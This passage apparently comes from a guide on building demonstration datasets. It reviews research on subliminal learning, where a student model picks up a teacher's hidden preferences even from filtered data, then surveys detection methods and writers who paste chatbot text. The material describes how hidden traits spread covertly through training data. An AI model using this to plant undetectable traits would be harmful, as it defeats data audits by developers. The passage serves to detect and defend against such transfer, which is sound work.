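Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA's rank setting limits how many independent directions each update can take. In their experiments with Qwen, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

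*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) rejects this conclusion. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell as the rank rose.

With about 26,000 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully trained one. With 500,000 different examples, full training also strongly transferred the preference. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model.

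LoRA therefore isn't necessary for the effect, but it can make it much stronger. Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so a typical project may see a weaker effect.

Feng and colleagues' results do not contradict Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the effect depends on context. Students trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf up to 50 percent of the time under that prompt, but at most 13 percent of the time with no system prompt. Before training, they named it 9 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same system prompt used in training, so they would not have seen this drop.

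The dispute affects the low-compute replicate models described earlier. A small LoRA model may pick up a hidden trait that the real assistant does not have. A fully fine-tuned model given only a small sample of the demonstrations may miss a trait that it would pick up from the full set.

It is also unclear how to prevent the transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that a penalty for departing from the base model, strong at first and weaker later, substantially reduced the transfer. Feng and colleagues tested other penalties that limit how far training moves the model, and these increased it.

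### When the student picks up a related trait

The student may also end up with a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on the outputs of a teacher with trait $z$ changed the probability of every candidate answer $z'$:

$$\text{gain}(z,z') = \text{average of } \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')}.$$

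The average covers ten questions, such as one about the model's favorite color. A gain of 0.7 means the answer became about twice as likely. In one case, a teacher that favored emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald".

Across 900 combinations of trait and experimental setting, the teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer 25 percent of the time. A random ranking of the 30 candidate answers would put it first about 3 percent of the time. Related traits, such as similar colors, tended to rise together in all 30 settings.

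Zhao and Zhong used only teachers and students that started from the same model. Still, their results suggest that asking a student only about the suspected trait can miss part of the transfer, much as checking only the topic of the demonstrations can miss traits that spread to other topics.

### What readers of demonstrations can miss

A reviewer usually reads one demonstration at a time, but a hidden trait may show only in patterns across thousands of them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from numbers written by a control teacher. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

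Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw that matched how often the biased teacher used each number. This destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the overall frequencies, which cannot be determined from any single sequence.

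A reviewer has more to examine in ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. The experimenters then removed every answer that mentioned the country or that a language model flagged as hinting at the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Later work found that subtle traces remained in such data and that people and models could often identify the preference from them.

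In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed from teacher to student this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Another approach is to reconstruct the teacher's guideline from its demonstrations. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt $s$ under which a model best predicts the data. If $s^*$ is the prompt the teacher actually had, the expected loss is

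$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The last term measures how far the predictions under $s$ are from those under $s^*$. It is never negative and equals zero when they match, so no other prompt can fit better than $s^*$ on average. The researchers first trained a string of numbers that works like a prompt, then had the model put it into words and kept the sentences that best fit the data. The result named the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common prompt-search methods never named it.

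The method even found traits in datasets that had not passed them on to a student model. But its success rate does not show how often it would report a trait in harmless data. The theory also assumes that the trait came from a prompt and that the investigator has the teacher's model, although the method worked across models in some tests.

Removing suspicious data doesn't reliably keep a model from picking up a trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) used attribution methods to rank parts of the training data by their influence on the trait. Training on the parts ranked least influential sometimes transmitted as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

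The developer therefore has to test the trained model as well. The developer can train one student on the teacher's demonstrations and a control student on an unrelated teacher's answers to the same prompts. It should then ask both students about many possible traits, with the system prompt that will be used in deployment.

### Writers who paste from a chatbot

Human writers may also submit a chatbot's answer as their own. In a 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarize abstracts. The study was small, and chatbots have improved greatly since. The study also covered quick online tasks, so the figure may be a poor guide to lawyers or doctors paid by the hour.

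Undisclosed use can make a project look better than it is. Suppose a share $q$ of every writer's demonstrations comes from the same chatbot, which hedges $d$ more times per answer than the average writer. Then

$$\text{variance between writers} = (1-q)^2\sigma_w^2, \qquad \text{shared bias} = qd.$$

In this example, the original variance between writers is 1.0 and the chatbot adds two hedges per answer. If every writer pastes half of their answers from the chatbot, the variance falls to 0.25 and the shared bias is one hedge per answer. The writers seem much more consistent, but the chatbot has moved them all in the same direction. If half of the writers paste all of their answers and the rest paste none, the average bias is the same but the variance rises to 1.5. The ICC alone therefore cannot show how much writers use a chatbot.

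The most similar problem in surveys is falsification, where an interviewer makes up some or all of an interview. Falsifiers and writers who submit a chatbot's text both save time by skipping the work the client is paying for. But falsifiers have to invent plausible answers themselves, so their answers may differ. Writers who use the same few chatbots submit demonstrations with the same habits, which makes the problem harder to find by comparing writers.

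### Correcting a suggested answer

Some writers edit a chatbot's draft before they submit it. People who are interviewed repeatedly for a survey are in a similar situation when an interviewer reads out their answer from last year and asks whether it is still correct. Saying yes is easier than thinking of a new answer, so old errors can survive.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, applied a related theory from survey coding, where one person checks the category another has given to an answer. They showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some wrong. They required half of the participants, chosen at random, to correct any value they rejected.

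This requirement made people reject fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones. In a simple comparison, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68 percent) than without it (66 percent), but the regression analysis showed no difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

People with negative attitudes to AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey at least a week earlier, but only 1,230 participants had taken it. A developer could add similar questions to the writer questionnaire described above.

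The kind of error mattered far more than the requirement. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors they had to understand the rules to spot. If writers are similar, they will correct a chatbot's typing errors and leave its mistaken reasoning in the demonstration. But finding numbers in a table is much simpler than editing prose, so the percentages themselves may not apply to writers.

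Agreement between editors is also weak evidence of quality if they all saw the same draft. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of AI suggestions may overestimate quality for this reason.

### Detecting undisclosed use

Survey organizations look for falsified interviews by checking how long each one took and whether its answers form unusual patterns. Olson and colleagues describe a study that tested such indicators on three interviewers known to have falsified data. The indicators helped in some respects and failed in others, and three interviewers are too few to show how often the indicators work.

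A writing platform can similarly record keystrokes, pasted text and time spent. A 400-word answer that appears within a minute is suspicious, but a writer can avoid suspicion by retyping a chatbot's answer slowly. Time spent is also a poor measure of care. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate once the analysis adjusted for other characteristics.

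Similarity checks compare each demonstration with several chatbots' answers to the same prompt. These answers share a subject, which can hide differences in style. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted what the models' answers to each prompt had in common, the accuracy of a classifier based on the meaning of the text rose from 66 to 84 percent. Writers' answers can also be compared with each other on the 200 prompts that two people answer in the earlier layout for 40 writers. If two answers are unusually alike, both writers may have used the same chatbot.

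Judging writers on many demonstrations is safer than judging them on one. Suppose a check flags 80 percent of pasted answers and 5 percent of original ones, and writers paste 10 percent of all answers. More than a third of the flagged answers will then be original. But over 50 demonstrations, a writer who pastes half of them will average about 21 flags, compared with 2 or 3 for a writer who pastes none.

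This comparison assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across the writers. A writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could trigger many, so the developer should first collect a few answers written under supervision and compare later work with those.

A developer could also let writers use chatbots and measure the influence. For each prompt, it would randomly assign the writer either no draft or a draft from one of several models, and save both the draft and the finished answer. It could then compare answers written with and without drafts to measure how much the drafts change the demonstrations, and compare results across models to see which model's habits the writers fail to remove.
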